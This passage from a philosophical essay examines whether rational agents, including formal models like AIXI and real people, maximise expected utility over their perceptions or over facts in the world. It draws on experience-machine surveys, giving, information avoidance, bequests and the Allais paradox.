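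The definition of an ideal agent can contain both norms and simplifications without saying which are which. A theorist might mean AIXI's maximisation as a standard for every agent and its reliance on reward as a convenient simplification. Wyeth and Hutter regard that reliance as a limitation and remove it, so they can hardly have thought of it as a requirement of reason.

### Kinds of simplification

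Some simplifications leave out things that make almost no difference. One of Colyvan's examples is ignoring the gravity of distant bodies in celestial mechanics, and Ruth's model likewise leaves out the colour of the car in front. Other simplifications misrepresent something that matters, because the true version is too hard to work with.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how quickly an accurate model becomes too hard to work with. A robot with opinions about only 50 logically independent propositions needs a probability for every combination of true and false, and there are 2⁵⁰ of these, more than a thousand trillion. Ruth could easily have opinions about 50 facts concerning the roads, such as whether it is raining and whether the bridge is open. Computer scientists therefore usually assume that the next state of the world depends only on the present one, and that the utility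 of a whole history is a discounted sum of the values of its states. Ruth's model makes a similar assumption when it counts the fiftieth minute in the car as no worse than the tenth, which is badly wrong when she is on the way to the airport.

A modeller can also make a model unrealistic to explore a pattern. Rohwer and Rice (2013), in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models*, discuss the Hawk-Dove game, in which imaginary animals competing for a resource either fight or back down. They argue that the philosopher Michael Weisberg's well-known account of idealisation does not capture why biologists build such models.

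Perception-based utility could be a harmless simplification or a misleading one. It leaves out nothing important if every difference an agent cares about shows up in its percepts, but it misrepresents what the agent wants if some of those differences don't, as when a friend is alive but seems dead.

### Is utility a mental state or a summary of choices?

Suppose Ruth takes the back road even on dry days, when it is slower. She might like the view of the estuary, or she might avoid the motorway because it runs past a school and she wants to spare the children her exhaust fumes. If utility is a mental state, these motives are different facts about Ruth, and only the first fits a utility function over percepts. If utility is a summary of her choices, the motives differ only when they would lead her to choose differently, for example on a foggy morning when the children are in school but she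 can't see the estuary.

Dietrich and List call these readings mentalism and behaviourism. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong form of behaviourism, in which "choice" and "utility maximization" are synonyms (Moscati, 2021, *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*). Critics replied that different combinations of belief and preference can produce the same choice. Ruth might avoid the motorway because she overestimates the chance of a jam, or because she estimates it correctly and hates jams. They also pointed out that some choices are mistakes. Ruth didn't take the road she forgot, but that doesn't show that she dislikes it.

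Dietrich and List argue for mentalism from the practice of science. In a normal science, people accept that the things the best theories refer to are real, as physicists do with electrons, unless there is some special reason to doubt the theories. Economics is a normal science, and its best theories of economic choice refer to beliefs and preferences. They conclude that beliefs and preferences are real.

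They add that economists can use evidence other than choices. In an example they take from Amartya Sen, a dinner guest who likes large apples politely takes the medium one when offered a small, a medium and a large. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples fits both choices, since he picks medium over small the first time and small over medium the second. He might be following a rule of politeness, or he might want his host's approval. His choices alone may not show which, but one could ask him, just as one could ask Ruth about the estuary.

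Moscati rejects the assumption that there is a well-established theory of choice to defer to. Some respectable theories explain choices by preferences, and others explain them by simple rules with no preferences at all. Anyone who accepted both literally would have to believe that preferences exist and also that only rules do. Moscati keeps the psychological vocabulary but allows that what it refers to may be fictional. This argument is a good objection to inferring that people have utility functions in their heads. It is a weaker objection on the narrower question about Ruth, who may have no utility function and still know whether she is thinking of the view or the children.

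Philosophers still disagree about whether to define preference by choice. Thoma (2021) argues in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* that even those who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should do so. Beck (2024) argues in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that the recent defences of this approach fail.

The best reading of utility may depend on whether a model is meant to describe decisions or prescribe them. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, prefers the mental-state reading for descriptive models but holds that normative decision theory needs the choice-based one. The choice-based reading is attractive for normative theory because it takes preferences as basic. The instruction to maximise expected utility then reduces to a set of constraints on preferences, such as transitivity, and nobody has to explain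 why a person should maximise some quantity in their head.

*Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by José Luis Bermúdez, contains an opposing argument. If preference is whatever choice reveals, decision theory has too little normative force, because it cannot restrict what someone chooses in a new situation. Suppose a tram line opens next to Ruth's house. If her preference between tram and car is whichever she takes, her first choice cannot be wrong, and consistency can constrain only her later ones.

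### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The choice-based reading also leads to a problem of triviality. Let π be any policy, however foolish, and give each history h the utility

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets utility 1 in every environment. No policy can get more, and a policy with any chance of departing from π gets less on average. So every agent maximises the expected value of some history-based utility function, including Ruth if she drives round a roundabout until she runs out of petrol.

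In an online forum debate about whether people have utility functions, one participant argued that any model that turns an agent's sensory inputs into actions can be made into a utility maximiser by adding a wrapper. The wrapper assigns a utility of 1 to the action the model selects and 0 to every other action, then performs the action with the highest utility. The wrapped model behaves just like the original and is hardly more complicated. The participant thought this useful because it puts people and machines of every design into one framework, where one can compare them and apply general theorems to them.

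A critic answered that the model selects the action before the wrapper assigns any utility, so the assignment doesn't affect the choice. The critic called the result a Texas sharpshooter's utility function, after the man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The defender replied that a computer could run a copy of any computable agent, so the wrapped program would do whatever the agent would do. That is true, but the prediction comes from running the copy. If a perfect copy of Ruth takes the back road, telling us that the back road has a utility of 1 adds nothing.

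The defender was right that such a function always exists, so its existence is not evidence of anything. The claim that Ruth maximises utility is informative about her only if we restrict what her utility can depend on. Setting her utility equal to minus the minutes in the car is a severe restriction, and the roundabout example contradicts it.

Restricting utility to percepts is much milder, but it is enough to avoid triviality, because a perception-based function cannot take actions as an input, as the function above does. Consider a driverless car whose percepts are a clock reading and a camera image. Neither shows whether its exhaust filter is on, but using the filter adds a minute to the journey. Suppose the car reliably chooses a 31-minute trip with the filter on over a 30-minute trip with the filter off. If its utility is perception-based, the percepts of the longer trip must have higher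 utility. But suppose the car also reliably chooses 30 minutes over 31 when the filter is broken. Then the percepts of the shorter trip must have higher utility, so no perception-based function fits both preferences. A history-based function fits them easily.

A utility function that gives every future the same number is still a loophole, because all choices tie and so every choice is optimal. Closing it requires treating the car's reliable choices as signs of a strict preference. If the driver is human, one must also say whether knowing that the filter is on counts as a percept, because if it does, a perception-based function can explain the choice.

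### When a conclusion survives a false assumption

A simplification is acceptable if the conclusion still roughly holds when a more realistic assumption replaces the false one. Showing that the assumption is false is not enough to reject it, since everyone may have known that from the beginning. For example, ignoring air resistance gives an accurate prediction of how long a cannonball takes to fall from a roof, but a very inaccurate one for a shuttlecock, so the simplification is acceptable only for the cannonball.

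The model assumes that Ruth cares only about her time in the car. But she may also care about the children by the motorway, whom she never sees. If sparing them her fumes is worth five minutes to her, the motorway costs her the equivalent of 25 + 30p minutes, and she prefers it only when p is below 1/6. The model is then still right that she will use the motorway if jams are rare enough, but its threshold is twice the correct one, and its prediction for dry days is wrong.

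The simple model fails more seriously when we ask whether Ruth would pay for an exhaust filter that makes no difference to her drive. It predicts that she would pay nothing, but if we include the children, she might pay a good deal. The model's assumption removes the only thing this question is about, so accuracy about journey times can't make up for it.

One can test the maximisation claim in the same way. Bell and colleagues suggest that the results of simple economic models may be more robust than their assumptions, because if behaviour strays too far from the model, a few people will exploit the opportunity and push the economy back towards the predicted state. Suppose, for example, that 3,000 people drive to work each morning by one of two routes. The back road takes 30 minutes, and the motorway takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 100 drivers on it. If everyone takes the faster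 route, 2,000 drivers end up on the motorway and both routes take 30 minutes.

Now suppose that 2,400 of the drivers never think about which route to take. Of these, 1,500 always take the motorway and 900 always take the back road. The other 600 look for the faster route. They split so that 500 join the motorway and 100 the back road, and again both routes take 30 minutes. The model still predicts journey times correctly, even though four drivers in five aren't maximising anything. But if roadworks add ten minutes to the motorway, the model predicts that half of its 2,000 drivers will leave. Only the 500 attentive ones leave, and the motorway takes 35 minutes. The assumption that every driver maximises was good enough for small changes in traffic, but it fails for large ones and was never a good guide to what any particular driver would do.

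Some philosophers doubt that one can test assumptions separately like this. In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Rice (2018) argues against justifying idealisations as harmless distortions of irrelevant features that one can isolate from the rest of a model. In his view, an idealised model distorts its subject as a whole, and universality can justify it, which is roughly the fact that systems with very different details behave the same way. The traffic result fits that description well, because many different mixtures of attentive and habitual drivers lead to equal journey times. The model of Ruth's motives is harder to defend in this way, because people with different motives behave differently when offered a filter.

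Relaxing an assumption is also harder than it sounds. *Deidealization* examines this difficulty with examples from economics. To stop assuming that Ruth cares only about minutes, we have to say what else she cares about and how much. There are countless ways to do this, and a conclusion that holds under one may fail under another. The problem is more acute for theorems. When a mathematician drops an assumption, the theorem may still hold, it may have a counterexample, or nobody may know which. If nobody knows, the original theorem is still true of every agent that satisfies the assumption, but we can't use it to draw conclusions about Ruth if she doesn't.

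## Whether people care about their experiences or about the facts

As a description of people, the domain claim can mean that they care only about their percepts (the strict claim) or that they care about their percepts among other things (the weak claim). The weak claim is hard to deny of anyone who has asked for an anaesthetic to avoid feeling pain. De Blanc's theorem assumes the strict claim, which is false of anyone with even one steady preference about something they will never perceive.

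### Nozick's machine

Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, asked his readers to imagine a device that could give them any experience they wanted. The customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, unaware that she is there and convinced that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out briefly to choose the next two. Other people can plug in as well, so she needn't stay outside to look after them. Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and he concluded that something matters to people besides how their lives feel from the inside. The machine resembles pill B in the two-pill case, extended to a whole life.

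He suggested three reasons for refusing. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people could build.

Nozick then imagined other machines that would satisfy some of these wishes. A "transformation machine" turns you into whatever sort of person you want to be, and a "result machine" produces in the world any result you would have produced. Someone who refuses the experience machine but would use the result machine cares about the state of the world. Someone who refuses both may also care about what she does herself, and a history-based utility function can represent that concern. Nozick found all these machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us.

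Let d be the value of the extra pleasure that the machine offers and k the value of contact with reality. A person refuses the machine when k is greater than d. If d is positive, a refusal shows that k is positive too, which contradicts the strict claim. But accepting shows only that k is smaller than d, so a person who plugs in may still care a great deal about reality. The share of people who refuse is therefore a minimum for the share who violate the strict claim, provided that they refuse for the reasons Nozick had in mind.

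Philosophers have mostly used the experience machine to try to refute the view that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this takes an extra step, because something isn't necessarily valuable just because most people value it. Testing the strict claim doesn't require that step, because the claim is about what people prefer.

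### How many people refuse

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested a shorter version, and 71% refused the machine. The majority was smaller among the American online workers surveyed in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of conference slides by Weijers (2018). Of the 140 who answered a version with a machine for one person, 58% said they should stay out.

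The wording may explain some of the decline. Weijers's later version told participants that they had already tried the machine, that their experiences in it were "vastly more enjoyable", and that they had no health problems there. It also told them to ignore the effects on their families and asked what would be best for the participants themselves. All of this raises d or lowers k. He also found that people who were interested in virtual reality or had often felt depressed in the past week were more likely to accept, though he warned that he had tested many variables without correcting for multiple comparisons.

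Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill. In BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024), Hindriks says that 53% of participants would take an "experience pill" and 89% would take a "functioning pill" that improved their general abilities. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the experience pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world. Someone who takes it can still raise her real children and write a real novel. The pill tests whether people want their feelings to suit their circumstances, so the 53% figure is not evidence for the strict claim, even though it seems to weaken Nozick's result.

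### Attachment to the life one has

A person might refuse the machine because she prefers her present life to any large change. Economists call an unreasonable preference for the way things are *status quo bias*. In 1994, the legal scholar Adam Kolber suggested testing for this by asking whether people would leave the machine if they were already in it. People who refuse to enter because they value reality should also choose to leave.

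Felipe De Brigard ran such a test in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). Ross (2022) quotes the scenario at length in *A Response to The Experience Machine*. A man comes to your door and tells you that neurophysiologists plugged your brain into an experience machine by mistake, so all your experiences so far came from a computer program. You can go back to your real life or stay connected. If you stay, he will remove your memory of the conversation.

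De Brigard gave each group of students a different description of the life outside, and the first three groups had 24 students each. The Chronicle of Higher Education and Ross report the results.

| What you learn about your real life | Return to reality | Stay connected |
|---|---|---|
| You are in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| You are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
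| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| It is "not at all like" your life so far (second experiment) | 41% | 59% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13% figure as the result of reversing Nozick's question, but it comes only from the prison version, and few people would need a special bias to prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. In a group of 24 students, the difference between 50% and 54% is one person.

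The Monaco version is hard for both simple theories to explain, because half of the students chose to stay. A student who valued reality above everything would have left, and so would a student who wanted only pleasant experiences and believed that a rich artist has more of them. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, virtual or not, and *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as a possible influence.

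But leaving this machine also means losing everyone you know, as the philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011. He also complained that the samples were small and that details of the procedure were missing. When he put a similar question to a broader sample in two countries, 71% chose to stay. His variations on the question indicated that losing relationships may explain much of the apparent bias. A student who stays to keep her friends might be attached to the experience of their company, or she might not fully accept that they are unreal.

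Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. He told students about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing a switch. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones in reality. Boris must now choose one for the rest of his life, and will forget the choice. When asked what was best for Boris himself, 55% of the students chose the machine, compared with the 16% who chose it in Nozick's scenario.

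In later slides, Weijers attributes about 16 percentage points of this difference to clearing up distracting features of Nozick's story, about 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and another 12 to splitting the stranger's past evenly between machine and reality. Only the even split directly removes the status quo, though choosing for a stranger may also weaken its influence. The wording also made the machine's advantage in pleasure much more explicit. Still, 45% chose reality for Boris, although they knew he had been least happy there.

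Even if bias explains why people refuse Nozick's machine, the strict claim may still be false. A student with a perception-based utility function could refuse because she dislikes abrupt changes in her experience. But the machine could avoid an abrupt change by continuing her present life with slightly better weather, and she would not remember ordering this. If she still refuses, she may be making a mistake, or she may want her actual life to continue. Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* defends the second attitude, arguing that it can be rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. Someone who feels this way about her friends has a preference about the friends themselves, which the strict claim rules out.

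### Distrust of the machine

Many participants don't accept the story as told. Some worry that the machine will break down, for example, although the scenario says that it works perfectly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weijers found that 34% of the students who preferred reality resisted the story in this way. Another 10% seemed to add details to it, such as that the machine was frightening. A further 9% said that coming out of the tank every two years would be depressing, a reason that fits the strict claim very well.

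Excluding all these answers removes at most about 35 of the 66 refusals. That leaves at least about 31, still more than twice the 13 students who chose the machine. This correction is rough, because people don't always know why they made a choice and those who accepted may have misread the story too. It also unfairly excludes some answers, such as "unnatural", which Weijers counted as an embellishment even though the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own objections to it.

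Training in philosophy seems to do little to prevent failures of imagination, which *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2019) found in 46% of the philosophers who preferred reality and 39% of the laypeople. The paper also mentions people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. A single utility function over percepts does not easily explain that combination, but neither does one over the world, unless people value reality more in their own lives than in other people's.

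Some participants refused because they had responsibilities to others. Critics of Nozick reasonably discount these answers as beside the point when the question is what makes a life good for the person who lives it. But these answers are among the most relevant in the data for testing the strict claim. A father in the tank would perceive happy children whatever happened to his real ones. If he stays out for their sake, his preference depends on how they actually are, not on how they will seem to him. He may have ignored Nozick's assurance that nobody needs him outside, but that is a mistake about the facts of the story, and his concern for the children would still violate the strict claim.

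A defender of the strict claim can reply that the father refuses because the thought of abandoning his children is painful now. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that pleasure forms all our desires, including those that seem to oppose it. Nozick partly anticipated this reply, asking what a few moments of distress could matter against a lifetime of bliss. But people do avoid the dentist, so a brief unpleasant feeling can outweigh a large later benefit. The defender can keep the domain claim but not the maximisation claim, since a father who gives up decades of pleasure to escape a bad minute is not maximising the total pleasure of his life.

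### What relationships add

Weijers asked another 101 online workers to imagine that all their family and friends had already accepted places in their own machines. Anyone who stayed outside would lose contact with them, while anyone who plugged in would seem to meet enhanced versions of them. In this version, 68% accepted a place, compared with 42% before. Weijers concluded that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable.

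We would expect this increase if people valued real contact with their families, but the strict claim predicts it too. Life outside has become lonelier, so its percepts are worse, and even a person who cared only about her own feelings would have more reason to enter the machine. The 32% who stayed out are more informative, because they would lose both the appearance and the reality of their families' company. Unless they distrusted the machine or misunderstood the offer, they must have wanted something it could not give them.

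### Two lives that feel equally good

In all these versions, the machine offers more pleasure. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that a person could value reality and still think Boris should choose the pleasure, because the pleasure is worth more. He saw signs of this in De Brigard's results, where far more people chose to stay in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, which sets d to zero. He also made the machine safe and split Boris's best experiences equally between the machine and reality.

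Of 81 online participants, 73 said that Boris should choose reality. Seven of the other eight gave explanations that suggested they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine was safer or more pleasant. If everyone had been indifferent and picked at random, about 40 would have chosen reality.

Rowland didn't offer the answer "it makes no difference", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a serious enough mistake to undermine the study. That seems too harsh. Rowland asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. People who care only about how Boris feels would also have no obvious reason to all prefer the same box. A better objection is that choosing reality requires no sacrifice in this version, so a slight suspicion that it matters is enough to decide the question. The result suggests that k is above zero for most people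 but gives almost no indication of its size.

For the strict claim, any k above zero is enough. But the two lives in Rowland's story are only equally *happy*, and could still contain different percepts. Perhaps participants imagined that a real life would be more varied or feel more meaningful. An exact indifference test requires lives with the same experiences. The philosopher Roger Crisp described such a pair. In one, a person writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and loves other people. The other feels identical throughout but takes place in a machine. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that we prefer the real life partly because its novel and discoveries benefit other people. If so, the preference may be weak evidence of what is good for the novelist, but it is still a preference for something outside her experience.

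People seem to give more weight to experiences when they rate lives than when they choose between them. *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) asked laypeople about a man who feels cheerful and satisfied because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated his life before and after they learned of the deception. According to the summary in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* by Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, his feelings dominated the ratings even for terms such as "good life", although the deception lowered those ratings more than it lowered ratings of whether he was "happy". Further experiments varied feelings and circumstances separately. Circumstances had an effect that Kneer and Haybron called sizeable, but feelings had a much larger one.

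Bronsteen and colleagues ran a similar test about a painter called Richard. They varied his happiness, whether he had wanted to be a painter, and his success, then asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well his life had gone for him. All three affected the ratings, and happiness had an especially strong effect.

These ratings are compatible with Rowland's result. If people give feelings a weight of 0.9 and facts a weight of 0.1, their ratings of a life will depend mostly on how it feels, but they will still choose the real life whenever the feelings are equal. Both results support the weak claim and count against the strict one. This evidence is limited because participants judged other people's lives and their answers had no consequences for them.

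### Choosing what one expects to make one happier

A more ordinary test of the strict claim is to ask people which option would make them happier and which they would choose. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones did this in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). One of their scenarios was a choice between a job paying $80,000 with enough time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 with time for only 6 hours. The two answers usually agreed, but some people systematically chose the option they expected to make them less happy. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, social status and family happiness helped to explain these choices.

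This is good evidence against the narrow theory that people choose whatever they expect to feel happiest, but weaker evidence against the strict claim, because a sense of purpose is also an experience. The happiness of one's family is a better counterexample, though one usually perceives that too. The choices were hypothetical, and the question about happiness may not isolate feelings. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean*, point out that researchers who use such questions differ on whether they assume the answers cover only the respondent's own life or the family's as well. If respondents already count their children's welfare when they predict their own happiness, agreement between their predictions and their choices is not evidence that they care only about how they feel.

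Economists also distinguish two meanings of *utility*. In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin use *decision utility* for the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and *experienced utility* for how good or bad the outcome feels while it lasts. They measure experienced utility by recording pleasure or pain from moment to moment and adding it up over time. A person who maximised her total experienced utility would rank outcomes the same way by both measures.

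A cold-water experiment showed how caring about experiences can differ from caring about the facts. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman and colleagues (1993) had participants hold a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one plus some more, yet 69% of participants chose it when they had to repeat one of the two. They seem to have relied on their memory of how each trial ended.

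Unlike the experience machine, this was a choice about real discomfort. It doesn't show that anyone cares about unperceived facts, since the water, the pain and the memory are all experiences. It counts against one combination of the two claims, in which people maximise a sum of momentary feelings. AIXI's utility is such a sum, but de Blanc's U need not be. Nozick gave another reason not to assume a sum when he suggested in 1989 that most people would prefer a life of increasing happiness to one of declining happiness, even if both contained the same total. That preference is about the order of experiences, so it contradicts the sum but not the strict claim.

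### Giving

People give money to strangers they will never meet, which looks like simple evidence that they care about facts beyond their experience. The economist James Andreoni, in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), separated two motives. A donor's utility can be written as

U(x, G, g)

where x is what she spends on herself, G is the total that the cause receives from everyone, and g is her own gift. A donor who cares about G wants the recipients to be better off and doesn't mind who pays. A donor who cares about g for its own sake wants to be the one who gives. Andreoni called the benefit she gets from this *warm glow*. If warm glow is a pleasant feeling, it belongs among her percepts.

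To tell these motives apart, one can take money from the donor and give it to the cause. Suppose Anna has $46, a foundation gives a child $4, and Anna adds $16, so she keeps $30 and the child gets $20. Now suppose $6 moves from Anna to the foundation's gift, so she has $40 and the child starts with $10. If Anna cares only about her own spending and the child's total, she will cut her gift by the full $6, to $10, which restores the $30 and the $20. Economists call this complete *crowding out*. If she cares about the act of giving, she will cut her gift by less. She might give $14, for example, because she is slightly poorer.

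Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie used this logic in *Why Do People Give?* (2017). They paired each participant with a child whose family had suffered a fire at home, and varied both the participant's money and the fixed gift that the child would receive from elsewhere. Earlier experiments had measured crowding out at only one level of giving by others, which can mislead. A child who already has plenty needs a donor's money less, but the donor may get just as much warm glow from giving it. A donor motivated by both warm glow and concern for the child should therefore show less crowding out when others give more. The researchers found this pattern but concluded that warm glow was weak and that concern for the child explained most of the giving.

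So most of these donors seem not to have given for the feeling of being generous. They could still have given in order to believe that a child was better off. A donor who wants to believe that the child has $20 worth of help will also cut her gift by $6 when someone else supplies the $6. The experiment separates G from g, but it cannot separate G from what the donor believes about G, because she believes what the experimenters tell her. Crowding out therefore contradicts one perception-based account of giving but is consistent with another.

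### Looking away

If people cared only about the recipient, they would want to know how their choices affected that person. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). A participant chose between A and B, with these payoffs in dollars for herself and an anonymous stranger.

| | A: you, stranger | B: you, stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 6, 1 | 5, 5 |
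| No conflict | 6, 5 | 5, 1 |

In the basic version, participants knew that they faced the conflict, and about 75% gave up a dollar so that the stranger would get five. In another version, the two rows were equally likely, and participants knew their own payoffs but not the stranger's. They could click a button to find out for free which row applied, but more than 40% didn't. When the conflict row applied, fewer than 40% chose the fair option B.

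A participant who cares enough about the stranger's money should click. Suppose that she values a dollar for the stranger as much as w dollars for herself. When she can see that the options conflict, she picks B if 5 + 5w is greater than 6 + w, that is, if w is above 1/4. If the payoffs are hidden and she doesn't click, A is worth 6 + 3w on average, because the stranger gets $1 or $5 with equal probability. If she clicks and then picks the option she prefers, she gets 5 + 5w half the time and 6 + 5w the other half, an average of 5.5 + 5w. This is greater than 6 + 3w exactly when w is above 1/4. Everyone who would pick B when the payoffs are visible should therefore click, and hiding the payoffs should not change how often the stranger gets a fair share.

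The study was small, with 19 people choosing in the first version and 32 in the second, but the effect has held up. Linh Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. Forty percent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants were given the information. The evidence fitted the idea that people avoid information so they can be selfish and still think well of themselves, though some participants may have been inattentive or indifferent.

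This is strong evidence for the weak claim, because what people know affects their choices even when the facts are the same. It doesn't prove the strict claim. Most participants looked, and some of them then paid to help a stranger who would never learn their names. They may have paid to avoid feeling guilty, but we can't tell from an experiment in which participants remember what they chose.

Economists have built models in which beliefs themselves have utility. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy's *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001) lets utility depend on feelings such as hope and dread before an outcome arrives. In Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005), people hold somewhat too optimistic beliefs, which balance the pleasure of looking forward against the worse decisions those beliefs lead to.

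Testing for Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, shows how such a model works. The child of an affected parent has a 50% risk of inheriting it, and a genetic test can detect it long before symptoms appear. Suppose she values being sure she will not get the disease at 10, being sure she will at 0, and being uncertain at 8, because she can usually put the danger out of her mind. The test would replace that 8 with an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5, so she will refuse it unless the better plans it allows for work, savings and family are worth more than 3 to her.

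Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey studied people at risk of Huntington's disease in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013). Few took the genetic test before they had symptoms, although it is accurate and cheap relative to the stakes. Untested people were optimistic about their health and made decisions such as when to retire as if they didn't have the disease. Worries about discrimination or family members may also discourage testing, but they don't explain the optimistic plans as well. The findings show that people care about their beliefs for more than their use in planning, but not that the disease matters to them only through those beliefs.

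### Legacies

Death ends a person's percepts, so what happens to her money afterwards can't affect them. If she cared only about her percepts, she would have no reason in her last moments to prefer one heir to another. She also wouldn't mind leaving money, since she could no longer spend it. The useful evidence is therefore what people give up earlier in life to leave an inheritance.

In *To Leave or Not to Leave* (2007), Wojciech Kopczuk and Joseph Lupton fitted a model of saving to data on elderly single Americans and estimated that about 70% had a motive to leave a bequest. On average, those people spent about 25% less on themselves. They also estimated that about four fifths of the group's net wealth would go to heirs, and that the bequest motive accounted for about half of this.

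The rest could be left by accident. People don't know when they will die or how much care they will need, so a cautious person who wants to spend all her money on herself will usually leave something. Michael Hurd's *Savings of the Elderly and Desired Bequests* (1987) compared retired people with and without children and found no sign that parents kept their wealth longer, as they should if they were saving for their children. Kopczuk and Lupton's estimate also depends on their model of saving, because nobody can observe a motive directly.

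Even people who deliberately save for their heirs may benefit from doing so while they are alive. Douglas Bernheim, Andrei Shleifer and Lawrence Summers argued in *The Strategic Bequest Motive* (1985) that parents use a prospective inheritance to influence their children. They found that children kept in closer touch with parents who had more wealth to leave. A parent who saves so that her children will visit has a perception-based motive, as does one who enjoys picturing her grandchildren at university.

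An offer that left the picture unchanged would separate these motives from concern for the grandchildren themselves. Suppose a bank offered a grandmother $10,000 now for permission to secretly keep the money in her will after she dies. It would erase her memory of the agreement and guarantee that she stayed confident in her will for the rest of her life. The strict claim predicts that she will accept if the negotiation itself isn't too upsetting. No study of bequests has tested such an offer, and the savings data cannot show how many grandmothers would refuse it.

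## Whether people maximise expected utility at all

The claim that people maximise expected utility concerns how they weigh risks, whatever they care about. A grandmother may care about her grandchildren themselves, rather than her perceptions of them, and still be bad at weighing risks on their behalf. Most of the evidence comes from choices between gambles for money, because an experimenter can state the prizes and probabilities exactly. People perceive the money they win, so these experiments test the claim equally well whether utility depends on percepts or on the world.

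### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate expected utility theory. The prizes are in millions of francs, and a draw from 100 numbered tickets determines which prize you get.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

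In the Allais paradox, people first choose between A, which gives them 100 million for certain, and B, which gives them a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between C, an 11% chance of 100 million, and D, a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people pick A, which makes them rich for certain, and then D, because a 10% chance of 500 million looks better than an 11% chance of 100 million. Someone who maximises expected utility would not strictly prefer both A and D, because the only difference between the two choices is that A and B both include an extra 89% chance of 100 million.

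Let u(x) be the utility of x million francs. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers A to B must have

u(100) > 0.01·u(0) + 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100)

and subtracting 0.89·u(100) from both sides gives

0.11·u(100) > 0.01·u(0) + 0.10·u(500)

If she also prefers D to C, then

0.01·u(0) + 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(0) > 0.11·u(100) + 0.89·u(0)

and subtracting 0.89·u(0) from both sides gives

0.01·u(0) + 0.10·u(500) > 0.11·u(100)

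This contradicts the earlier result. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of u, so it applies to cautious people and gamblers alike.

In the table, A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so those tickets give no reason to prefer either option. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who picks A should therefore pick C, and picking A and D is inconsistent. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern expected utility theory, picked A and D when Allais asked him. He later set out the choices in a table like this one, decided that he had made a mistake, and changed his second answer to C. Savage was treating the theory as a norm, but his first answers were still evidence against it as a description of how people choose.

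The derivation assumes that winning nothing is equally bad in both choices. Someone who picks B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain fortune, and may feel much worse than someone who picks D and draws the same ticket. If the two disappointments have different utilities, the contradiction disappears. De Blanc's utility function allows this because the offer is a percept, so "saw A and B, won nothing" and "saw C and D, won nothing" are different sequences. An unrestricted utility function over percepts can therefore fit the Allais choices, much as some utility function fits any behaviour. The experiments test maximisation together with the assumption that utility depends on the money.

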